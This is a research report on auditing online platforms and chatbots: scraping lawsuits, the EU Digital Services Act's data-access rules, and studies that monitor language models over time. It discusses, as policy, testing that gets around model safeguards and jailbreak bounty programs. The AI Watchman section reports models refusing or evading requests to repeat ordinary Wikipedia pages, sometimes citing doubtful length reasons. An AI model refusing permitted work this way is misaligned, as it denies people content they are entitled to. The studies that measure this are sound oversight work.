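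Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, won two rulings in 2024. In January a judge ruled against Meta, finding that collecting public pages without logging in did not count as "using" Facebook or Instagram under their terms. In May another judge rejected X's contract claim on the broader ground that it conflicted with federal copyright law. X did not own its users' posts, yet its terms banned copying them even where copyright law would permit it as fair use. Rub thought this reasoning could threaten almost every contractual ban on scraping, but doubted that the ruling would settle the question.

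The Meta ruling offers some reassurance to auditors who need only public pages, but recommendation feeds are usually not public. To test how an account's history changes its feed, an auditor normally has to log in, which requires accepting the platform's terms.

### Breaking a digital lock

Google's case against SerpApi relies on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) rather than on a contract. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work, or providing tools for doing so. Google argued that SearchGuard, its system for blocking automated searches, was such a measure. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted every query as a separate act, an auditor who sent 100 queries a day for a year could owe at least $7.3 million.

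On July 20, 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed Google's claims. According to PPC Land, the judge found that many result pages contain only links and facts that nobody can copyright, so SearchGuard does not control access to a protected work on those pages. Other pages show copyrighted material such as licensed images, but Google had not shown that the owners had authorized SearchGuard to protect it. The judge let Google try again on the second point but not the first.

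Eleven days later, a federal judge in New York let the main claims go ahead in a similar case, *Reddit v. SerpApi*. Reddit had sued SerpApi and its customer Perplexity for obtaining Reddit posts through Google's results. The table compares the two decisions, using accounts by PPC Land, Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* and Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

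| | Google's case (California) | Reddit's case (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Does SearchGuard protect copyrighted work? | Not on pages that contain none | Plausibly, because excerpts of several sentences can be creative enough |
| Did the copyright owners authorize it? | Google's licences did not show this | Plausibly, through Reddit's user agreement and its contract with Google |
| Did SerpApi get around it? | Google alleged enough | Reddit alleged enough |
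| Result | Claims dismissed | Main claims continue |

Part of the difference is that Google was trying to protect its result pages in general, including those with no content to protect, while Reddit was suing over posts, some of which it had written itself. The New York judge also pointed out that Google had only alleged that it had licences, while Reddit had described what its agreements required.

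SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard could not be a lock, because any human visitor could read the same page. The New York judge disagreed and compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens only for a home's residents. A barrier may therefore be a lock even if it keeps out only programs. However, merely asking programs to stay away does not count as a lock. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, as quoted by Barry Sookman (2025), a court compared robots.txt files, which ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, to a "keep off the grass" sign.

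On August 10 Google filed a new complaint that set out the terms of its licences. Search Engine Journal reported that one contract required Google to make commercially reasonable efforts to protect the licensed content from outside access. On November 9 the California judge dismissed this complaint too. According to Novaknown, she found that even the Reddit licence did not show that the copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard. The two courts seem to disagree about how specific an owner's permission has to be, since the New York judge thought broad permission was enough.

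Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that Google had until November 30 to file a third version of its complaint. If it did not, the court would dismiss the case for good. There appear to be no reports that it filed one. Schwartz stresses that the judge never ruled that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

The California decision protects auditors less than its result suggests. The judge accepted that disguising a program as an ordinary browser and rotating its internet addresses would count as circumvention if the restricted page contained protected work. Auditors have used the same techniques to avoid being blocked. They also cannot know before a search whether the page will contain a long excerpt from Reddit. If it does, Reddit might sue in New York.

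Paying someone else to do the scraping may not protect auditors either. The New York judge found that Perplexity could be liable because it allegedly set the parameters and ran the queries through SerpApi's tool. Researchers who use SerpApi, as Grossman and colleagues did, also choose the queries, places and devices, so the same reasoning might apply to them. Nobody has sued them, and a company has much less reason to sue over a small academic study than to sue a commercial rival.

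### Who can take the risk?

A researcher cannot easily get a court's permission in advance. Sandvig and the others needed almost four years and the ACLU's lawyers to get a ruling on a study they had not yet run. In 2024 Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst represented by the Knight Institute, asked a court to confirm that he could release a browser extension and study its effects. The extension would let Facebook users unfollow everything in their feeds. The judge dismissed the case that November as premature because the extension did not exist yet.

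The risk is smallest for auditors backed by an institution. A newsroom or large university has lawyers who can answer a threatening letter, though a cautious university may prefer to cancel the project. A doctoral student or small nonprofit may have to stop as soon as the letter arrives, even if they would have won in court. AlgorithmWatch, for example, stopped before any judge had considered whether Facebook was right.

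The best direct evidence that legal risk discourages research is a September 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, conducted two months after X sued CCDH. Reuters reported that researchers had cancelled 30 projects about X, suspended 47 and moved 27 to other platforms. Most respondents feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of its data. But X had ended free access to its API that year, and the totals do not separate researchers who feared a lawsuit from those who could not pay for access. People with cancelled projects may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

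Counts of published audits are even harder to interpret. YouTube overtook Facebook in number of audits between Bandy's count and the later one by Urman and colleagues, and even the later count included almost no audits of Instagram. Facebook's treatment of NYU and AlgorithmWatch may have driven researchers toward YouTube, but YouTube is also easier to study, since a scripted browser can play videos there without an account. Google Search was the most audited system, although Google's rules prohibit automated queries. Researchers evidently ignore a ban that nobody enforces against them, so how a company treats individual projects may influence researchers more than its written terms do.

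Official access would remove much of the legal risk, but companies do not always offer it. Google's Custom Search API is closed to new customers and will shut down on January 1, 2027, according to Novaknown, and only selected partners can use its API for searching the full web. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from large platforms.

### The terms of language models

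People who monitor language models have a large advantage over those who monitor social media feeds, because the main providers sell API access that lets a program send questions every day without pretending to be a person. But in 2025, OpenAI's terms for its consumer app, ChatGPT, prohibited customers from extracting output automatically, and Anthropic's consumer terms allowed scripts only through its API or with explicit permission. Anyone who wants to monitor what ordinary app users see therefore faces much the same legal problem as an auditor of Facebook.

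Other clauses restrict what a monitor may ask. The 2025 terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all included some form of ban on trying to get around a model's safeguards. Google made an exception for its own testing programs, and Anthropic for people it had authorized. These bans affect anyone who tracks whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, because the test looks like misuse. OpenAI also banned trying to discover the "underlying components" of its models. That clause is probably aimed at people who copy models, but a broad reading might cover a study that tries to infer whether the company has replaced one model with another.

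Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues examined the policies of seven AI developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Several companies promised not to sue people who looked for ordinary security flaws, but these promises generally did not cover research into harmful or biased output. The researchers' examples of enforcement were account suspensions. Midjourney, for instance, banned an artist who had shown that its image generator could produce near copies of film stills.

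Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research, provided that the researchers followed its rules for reporting flaws and protected users' privacy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts. Criminals could claim to be researchers, so the group suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, or that companies could review suspensions through a fair appeals process. The group did not want developers alone to choose who may test their models.

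More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The companies made no joint commitment in reply, though some offered narrower programs. In August 2024 Anthropic started paying invited testers up to $15,000 for finding ways around its safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI ran a similar program on biological risks and required testers to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Both companies also give some researchers free API credits. These programs help pay for testing or find specific flaws, but they don't suit monitors well, because monitors need to ask the same questions for years and publish the answers whether or not the company likes them.

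Researchers also asked the US government for an exemption from Section 1201 of the DMCA for work on harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. Its main reason was that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from terms of service and account bans, which an exemption would not change.

For monitors, a suspended account may be a more immediate danger than a lawsuit, because each missed day leaves a permanent gap in the record. Of Longpre and colleagues' two commitments, only the technical safe harbour addresses suspensions. Both would be voluntary, and a company could withdraw them after an embarrassing finding. The ACLU brief notes that the Knight Institute wants Congress to create a statutory safe harbour for public-interest research that protects privacy. Companies could not withdraw a statutory protection by rewriting their terms.

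## Have legal rights of access replaced audits from outside?

Legal rights of access have not yet replaced outside audits, although the European Union has gone further than the safe harbour that researchers want in the United States. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. But in mid-September 2026, almost a year after researchers could first apply for non-public data, regulators had not approved any applications.

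The Act's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates and supervises them. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children. They must also undergo independent audits, publish a database of their ads and give researchers data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

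### Two routes to data

Article 40 of the Act contains both routes. The first covers publicly accessible data, such as public posts. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, researchers apply directly to the company, and nonprofits can qualify as well as universities.

The second route covers non-public data and is open only to researchers vetted by a regulator. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. It took effect on October 29, 2025, according to *Technical conditions and procedures*, a notice from Bulgaria's communications regulator, CRC.

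The regulation gives examples of data that researchers can request, many of which outside auditors could not see. They include records of what individual users saw and did, which The Markup's panel captured only in part, and the prices of ads, which Ali and colleagues could not observe for other advertisers. Researchers can also request the results of A/B tests, which the Northeastern team had to treat as noise, and logs of changes to content moderation systems.

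A company's logs may go back years, so researchers who obtain them could date an old change even if nobody outside the company had collected a baseline. However, each request sets a date when access ends, so researchers who want to keep monitoring a platform would eventually need a new request.

### What an application involves

Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its European base. The regulator in the platform's country always makes the final decision, and for most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

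Applicants must belong to a research organization, which probably excludes most newsrooms. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must also explain how they will protect the data and why they need it to study a systemic risk in the EU. Researchers who want to study several platforms must apply separately for each one.

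If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researchers will get access. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, the company can ask for changes only if it does not have access to the data, or if sharing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. In either case, it must propose another way to provide access.

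| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides whether to send a request | 80 working days, with extensions |
| Company asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides choose a mediator and start | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |

A dispute that used all of these limits would take more than seven months, even without extensions. The regulator can refuse mediation and does not have to accept its outcome. The company could also go to court. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide for companies, advises that a company that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to appeal as soon as it receives the request.

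### The companies' objections

While the EU was drafting the rules, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. In a September 2026 lecture, Katrin Weller of GESIS, the institute behind the browser extension described earlier, replied that the same companies regularly sell such data to customers, according to notes by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

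That reply works well for public posts, which X sells through its API. It is weaker for a record of everything a person has watched, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal began with data that an academic had collected. To address this, the regulation lets regulators require a secure computer system on which researchers can analyse the data but not take copies away. Either the company or an outside provider can run this system.

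Companies also have a reasonable case for keeping some information secret, such as the exact rules of a spam filter. The European Commission therefore lets commercial concerns affect how researchers get access, but does not accept them as a reason for automatic refusal.

A less prominent dispute is over what counts as "data", which neither the Act nor the regulation defines. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies take advantage of this by limiting the term to aggregated, anonymized datasets that they have defined in advance. Aggregation protects privacy, but it would have hidden some of the most useful findings from panels, such as how few of Robertson's participants made most of the visits to unreliable news sites.

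### Results so far

By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, ad transparency and AI features.

The limit of eighty working days from that date fell around September 10, but on September 16 Bruns recorded Weller as saying that regulators had not approved any applications. Regulators can extend the limit, and Weller described several rounds of questions before a regulator considered an application for approval. Matheson mentions a report that the Irish regulator had rejected one.

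However, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (September 4, 2026) that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews were taking readers from news sites. AlgorithmWatch may have applied for access but not yet received approval.

If Weller was right, the companies had not yet had a chance to object to a request, so the delay came from the vetting and the demands on applicants. Companies had also contributed to the delay by publishing what Weller called superficial catalogues of their data. Researchers who don't know what a company stores have to guess what to ask for.

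The Commission has enforced access to public data more actively. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including its treatment of researchers. The Commission objected that X's terms banned even eligible researchers from scraping its public data. This matters to outside auditors because the Commission treated a contractual ban on scraping as a possible breach of the law, whereas US courts have mostly asked whether the researcher broke the contract.

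In October 2025 the Commission also issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. It appears not to have made a final decision on those findings. AliExpress avoided a final decision by making commitments that the Commission accepted.

Researchers have also gone to court to get access. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, access to public data about Germany's upcoming election. X contested the order, and the dispute continued after the election. Peers notes that courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act themselves or must leave enforcement to regulators.

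### Audits that the companies pay for

The Act also requires an independent audit of every designated service each year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Guidehouse had a similar relationship with Meta, but a court settlement gave it precise targets to check. "Systemic risk" is much vaguer. Other researchers have warned that without concrete methods the audits could become "audit-washing", in which a superficial check makes a company look responsible.

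*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the company's reasons and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Auditors can evidently give failing grades to the companies that pay them, but the first failing grade did not lead Pornhub to change its policy.

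Scott and Jahangir also caution that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. TikTok, for instance, reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. The number is hard to interpret because it is unclear how many AI-generated videos went without a label. An outside auditor could estimate this by checking a random sample of videos.

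Meta's scam ads are a more serious example. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a risk that remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. If the finding stands, four yearly rounds of assessment and audit did not get Meta to deal with a risk it had already identified.

Auditors could do more with the access they have. In *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) argue that a valid audit requires meaningful access to a company's algorithms and test systems. All five did this work at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They point out that almost all published audit methods are designed for outsiders without such access, and sort the methods by purpose instead of by how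 the data were collected. The last column below gives examples that fit their definitions.

| Study design | When it is suitable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-uncovering | Nobody yet knows that a risk exists | Sweeney's finding that names affected ads about arrest records |
| Reverse-engineering | The risk is known, but not what drives it | Ali and colleagues' removal of text and pictures from ads |
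| Interface design | The layout or features of the service may add to the risk | A study of whether X's paid checkmark misleads users |
| Risk-measuring | Someone needs to know how much the algorithm contributes | Hosseinmardi and colleagues' counterfactual bots |

The researchers expect auditors to combine these designs. For example, a study that measures risk often starts from a harm that an earlier study uncovered. An auditor with inside access could also use the same design with better data. Hosseinmardi and colleagues needed bots to estimate what YouTube's recommendations added, while a paid auditor could ask YouTube for the results of its experiments on real users.

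### What X's published code revealed

Source code is another kind of inside information. The Act does not mention it, but does not rule out requests for it. X published its recommendation code voluntarily. Bekavac and Mayer used it to test how much an auditor could learn from such a release.

They followed one post through the system, a reply by a user with a paid blue checkmark. X is deciding whether to show it to someone who does not follow that user. The post competes with roughly 1,700 others, and the code discards it if it is more than 48 hours old. A model called Navi then predicts the probability of 15 kinds of reaction, such as a like or a reply. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get a score. With the published settings, the code cuts this score to 56% of its value because the post is a reply and comes from an account the viewer does not follow. Finally,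 the code can remove the post if Grok, X's language model, has labelled it as spam, violent or adult content.

The order of the feed depends on Navi and the weights, and X released neither the model nor the weights it uses. All 30 weights in the published code are set to zero, which would give every post the same score. In an invented example, post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has chances of 5% and 3%. If likes and replies count equally, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.08. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, as documentation from 2023 indicated, B ranks higher, with 0.86 to A's 0.37.

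The code did reveal things that tests of the feed could not have. Grok can label each post as politically left, right or neutral, and X can record how many posts of each kind it has shown to each user. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. Sock puppets and panels could not detect a label that does not affect the feed. The code cannot show whether X has switched the recording on, or what else it does with the counts.

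They also found that the 2023 version multiplied the scores of posts from users with a blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. X no longer uses those boosts, but the checkmark is still an input to Navi, so paying for it might raise a post's score, lower it or make no difference. X could test this by scoring the same posts with and without the checkmark, and vetted researchers could ask for the results.

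The release still includes some old code that the current system never uses. This code contains 36 references to settings that no longer exist. Auditors who did not check which parts the system still used could easily report a boost that X had already dropped.

The release also gives little indication of when X made each change, because the 2025 update arrived as a single batch of more than 65,000 new lines. Bekavac and Mayer want X to update the public code whenever the live system changes, mark which parts are in use and publish the real settings. They also want X to publish Grok's instructions and figures on how accurate its labels are. Even then, they think auditors would have to observe the running system to know which features affect recommendations.

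### What exists for language models

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

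The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations never involve a web search, and it is unclear how far the rules cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess ordinary chat anyway, because the Act extends to a service's "related systems". This matters for monitoring because a change in how ChatGPT gives medical or political advice could affect people who never use its search function.

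No other stand-alone chatbot had followed by October 18, when Peers last updated his summary. Some AI features, however, are built into designated services. Google's AI Overviews are part of Google Search, and the Commission has opened an investigation into X's use of Grok. According to Scott and Jahangir, X discussed sexual images made with AI in this year's risk report mostly as a problem that came from elsewhere.

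From January, vetted researchers will be able to request non-public data from OpenAI. A log of when OpenAI changed the model or its instructions would be especially valuable, because outsiders could compare those dates with shifts in their own records. Such a request seems possible because the regulation's list of example data is not exhaustive, but researchers would have to convince a regulator that they needed the log to study a systemic risk in the EU.

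The route to public data fits a chatbot less well. A post on X is visible to many people, while ChatGPT writes each answer for one user in a private conversation. Hardly any of ChatGPT's output is public on a narrow reading, but a broad reading would include any answer that anybody could get by typing the same question. Nobody has yet tested either reading, but the broad one might allow eligible researchers to query the app with a script, which OpenAI's terms prohibited in 2025. The Commission's objection to X's scraping ban would support their case.

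The EU's separate AI Act applies to models whether or not they are part of a search engine. Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, took effect in August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, it can test the model through an API or by other means, including access to source code. It can appoint independent experts to do this for it.

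Those experts work on the Commission's questions. The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the DSA, so researchers cannot use the Act to demand access for their own studies. Anthropic's Claude is not designated under the DSA, so researchers in Europe still depend on the access the company chooses to sell or grant.

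## Which of these methods have been tried on language models, and what carries over?

Most researchers who monitor language models pay for the same API access as any other customer. Some send fixed questions at regular intervals, and a few have tried scripted users. Marketing firms have adapted rank tracking to chatbots, while researchers who run panels have only begun to record people's conversations with chatbots. Sending fixed questions is the most developed of these methods, and the people who use it have had much the same problems as those who tracked search rankings.

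### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In mid-2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4, the best model behind ChatGPT at the time, had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI still offered both versions of each model through its API, so the researchers could ask them the same questions. Search auditors never had this option, because Google doesn't let anyone query its past rankings.

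The most striking result came from asking the models whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime and telling them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and its average answer shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

Those figures come from a revised version of the study. The first version used only prime numbers, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". On the original test, this change in the default answer looked like a loss of skill. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the study had confused capability, what a model can do,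 with behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Companies regularly adjust behaviour through fine-tuning, a cheap form of extra training, so a change in behaviour doesn't show that a model has lost an ability.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, and the March version still scored 84%. The two teams chose different composites, which explains why this score seems to contradict the claim that both versions were guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor used only numbers with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where only about 5% of composites are that difficult. The March version could get many of the others right just by checking whether a number was even or ended in 5. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which gives a score of about 50% on any test with equal numbers of primes and composites.

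The revised figures also support the objection. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the gap seen with the instruction therefore arose because the June version no longer wrote out its reasoning when asked. Similarly, on programming questions, the June version added ordinary text around its code, and the researchers counted code as a failure unless it ran exactly as written.

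The study showed that a hosted model can change a lot in three months, enough to break software built on it. It was a poor guide to whether the model had become worse. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "very difficult to say" in general (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) asked whether such tests measure something about the model or only an artifact of the prompt. A monitor can reduce the risk of measuring an artifact by asking each question in several ways and making sure that no single response pattern, such as always answering "no", produces a high score.

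### Four months of election questions

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to continuous monitoring. The team wrote 573 questions about the election, each in 22 versions, for a total of 12,606 prompts. They sent most of these to 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. Eight of the models had no internet access, three were copies the team had connected to Google Search, and one was Perplexity's search-based model. The team published all the answers, so other researchers can apply their own measures, as they can with the Stanford archive of candidate searches from 2018.

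The researchers separated questions that the news might affect, such as who would win, from questions about things like the election process or a candidate's upbringing. They also added 32 questions unrelated to elections, taken from standard tests. If a model without internet access suddenly answers the non-news questions differently, the news can't be the cause.

To compare answers with different wording, they used software that turns a text into 384 numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how far each day's answer was from the average answer to that question. Like a search volatility index, this distance shows that the answers changed, but not in which direction or whether the change matters.

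Sudden, lasting shifts appeared on September 3, September 24 and October 2. The October shift occurred only in GPT-4o, just when OpenAI's API began using a newer version of that model. This is good evidence that the method can detect a real update.

The researchers found no clear reason for the September shifts. The first affected several models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Two rival companies are unlikely to have updated several models on the same day, and the team was using a dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic should not have been changing. A change to the team's own software is at least as plausible. According to a footnote, the researchers switched to a different Perplexity model on September 3, so somebody may have edited the software that day, and a small change in the instructions could have affected several companies' models at once.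 The researchers don't suggest this, and it doesn't easily explain why answers about predictions shifted while those about the election process did not.

The change in content was also slight. Before September 3, Claude declined to predict how men and women would vote. Afterwards it still declined, but began with an apology. A monitor that collects thousands of answers can detect a change in wording that no voter would notice.

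Another shift almost certainly came from the team's own settings. The researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to save money, and the search-connected models often reached this limit before they had answered the question. GPT-4o's search-connected results jumped in mid-October, at the same time as the number of unfinished answers rose.

Answers from the models without internet access also varied from day to day. The researchers had set these models to always choose the most likely next word, which should have made their answers repeatable. Sending some questions twice on the same day would have measured this noise directly, as duplicate accounts do in search audits.

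The study cost the team $33,482, and OpenAI and Google contributed another $11,300 in free credits. That paid for less than four months.

### How AI Watchman tracks refusals

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks which subjects language models refuse to write about. One of its creators, Danaé Metaxa, also led the 2018 search archive.

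The team started with 421 topics. Most came from the Pew Research Center's research topics, and 20 came from a study of censorship on the Chinese web. For each topic, the researchers selected up to ten Wikipedia pages, for a total of 3,121 different pages. They used a fixed version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results, and translated all the pages into Chinese.

Every two weeks, a program sends the words "repeat after me" and the text of each page to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It then searches the replies for phrases such as "I can't repeat". Once a week it also runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags violent, sexual or hateful text. The prompt is unlike anything a normal user would type, but any departure is easy to spot because the model should return the same text every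 time.

The average refusal rate was 1.2% for GPT-5, 2.5% for DeepSeek in English, 2.7% for DeepSeek in Chinese and 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The moderation endpoint flagged 2.4% of the pages. One would expect low rates for encyclopedia articles, but the rates varied widely by subject. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of pages on topics that are sensitive in China, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5.

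The models also differed in consistency. Over several rounds, DeepSeek sometimes repeated and sometimes refused the same page for only seven pages in English and three in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 did so for 173 pages. One request per page is therefore a reasonable test of DeepSeek but a poor test of GPT-4.1. The amount of noise in Google's results similarly differed between local and political queries.

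AI Watchman's count leaves out evasive answers. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat text about Taiwan in April 2025, it instead produced a passage calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 often offered a summary or a version without the graphic parts. OpenAI had been moving from flat refusals toward such partial answers, so some of the drop from 3.9% to 1.2% may reflect a change in how its models refuse. The team also had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases for GPT-5, much as rank trackers must rewrite their parsers when Google changes its pages.

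Refusals that cite length are also hard to interpret. In the first round, GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 103 of its 166 refusals. From August 15, 2025, the system responded to such a refusal by trying again with only the first 19,000 characters, about the length of a typical page in the set, and counted a refusal only if the model refused again. Even so, GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8% of its refusals. The researchers doubt that length was the real reason, because GPT-4.1 had often repeated longer pages, but they can't be sure. A count made up mostly of such refusals is therefore an uncertain measure of how a company treats social issues.

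### Did refusals about Israel and abortion rise?

AI Watchman's best-known findings are two apparent changes that OpenAI had not announced. In one, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% on August 18, 2025 to 60% on September 1, during ceasefire negotiations over Gaza. GPT-5 showed no such increase. Dai and colleagues suggested that OpenAI might have been responding to outside pressure.

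The new rule for long pages took effect three days before August 18, the first of those dates. A second attempt can turn a refusal into an answer but never the reverse, so the rule can only lower the measured refusal rate and could not by itself have caused a rise. However, a round takes about ten days and is dated by when it finished, so the August 18 round may have started before the rule took effect. If part of it ran under the old procedure, its refusal rate was too high compared with the later one, and the real increase was larger than the measured one.

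Missing data are a more serious problem. Two of the rounds below were incomplete. A complete round has 3,774 items, because some pages belong to several topics.

| Model | Date | Items covered | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | August 18 | 2,650 | 95 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | August 26 | 3,774 | 183 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | September 1 | 3,774 | 194 | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek (English) | August 14 | 3,774 | 96 | 2.5% |
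| DeepSeek (English) | August 29 | 1,480 | 69 | 4.7% |

DeepSeek's refusal rate nearly doubled in two weeks even though its number of refusals fell, probably because the pages missing from the second round were mostly ones it would have repeated rather than refused. Missing pages could have had the opposite effect on GPT-4.1, whose first round lacked 30% of them. Comparing only the pages present in both rounds would remove this problem, as panel researchers can compare only the people who took part throughout.

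The Israel finding also rests on small numbers. A topic has at most ten pages, so a rise from 20% to 60% means at most four more refusals. If GPT-4.1 had a constant 40% chance of refusing each of ten pages, it would refuse two or fewer in about one round out of six, and six or more equally often. A low round followed by a high one would be rare for any particular topic (about 1 in 36), but AI Watchman follows hundreds of topics, and people notice the ones that jump. The finding is a good reason to investigate further but weak evidence of a new policy. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) now write more cautiously that the refusal rate "may have substantially increased".

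The abortion finding is partly stronger, because the researchers followed it up. In early September GPT-5's refusal rate for the abortion pages went from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. These figures represent two and three pages. The researchers then sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

- It refused "History of abortion" every time.
- It refused "Abortion" 88 times and gave evasive answers the other 12.
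- It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although AI Watchman had never recorded a refusal for that page.
- It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page included as a control.

The third result shows how misleading a single request can be. The repeats also lack a baseline, since nobody had sent these pages 100 times in August. Still, if GPT-4.1 had been refusing "Abortion" 88% of the time all along, the chance of it not refusing the page in two consecutive rounds would have been only about 1%. So the researchers' conclusion that refusals probably rose is reasonable for GPT-4.1. They reported no such test for GPT-5, whose previous round had also been incomplete.

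Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that such data can't prove what caused the change. They suggested it might be connected to a bill against mailing abortion pills, which Texas legislators passed on September 3. But GPT-5's stated reasons were dosages and "potentially dangerous procedural details", which could equally point to a general restriction on medical instructions. Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's rate returned to normal a week later.

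### What would enough repetition cost?

AI Watchman sends each prompt once per round. Metaxa and Engler now recommend 15 to 25 repeats to get a reliable result. At 20 repeats, 3,121 prompts would produce 62,420 answers per model per round.

One pass costs about $55 for GPT-4.1, $150 to $210 for GPT-5 and $10 for DeepSeek in both languages. Twenty passes would cost $4,300 to $5,500 per round, or $111,800 to $143,000 for a year of fortnightly rounds. Even then, the result for a single page would be rough. If a model refuses a page half the time, 20 requests give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a jump in the refusal rate from 10% to 90%, but not from 40% to 50%.

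For what it spends now, the team could test about 156 pages 20 times each, but it would have to drop most of its topics. As a compromise, it could keep the single pass over everything and add a fixed sample of pages that the program always sends 20 times. Repeating only the pages that seem to have changed is cheaper, but it leaves the researchers without a baseline, as happened with the topic of abortion.

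### Can anyone track a ranking inside a chatbot?

Companies that once paid to follow their position on Google now want to know whether chatbots recommend them. Several firms sell "visibility trackers", which send product questions to chatbots and report how often each brand appears or how high it is listed.

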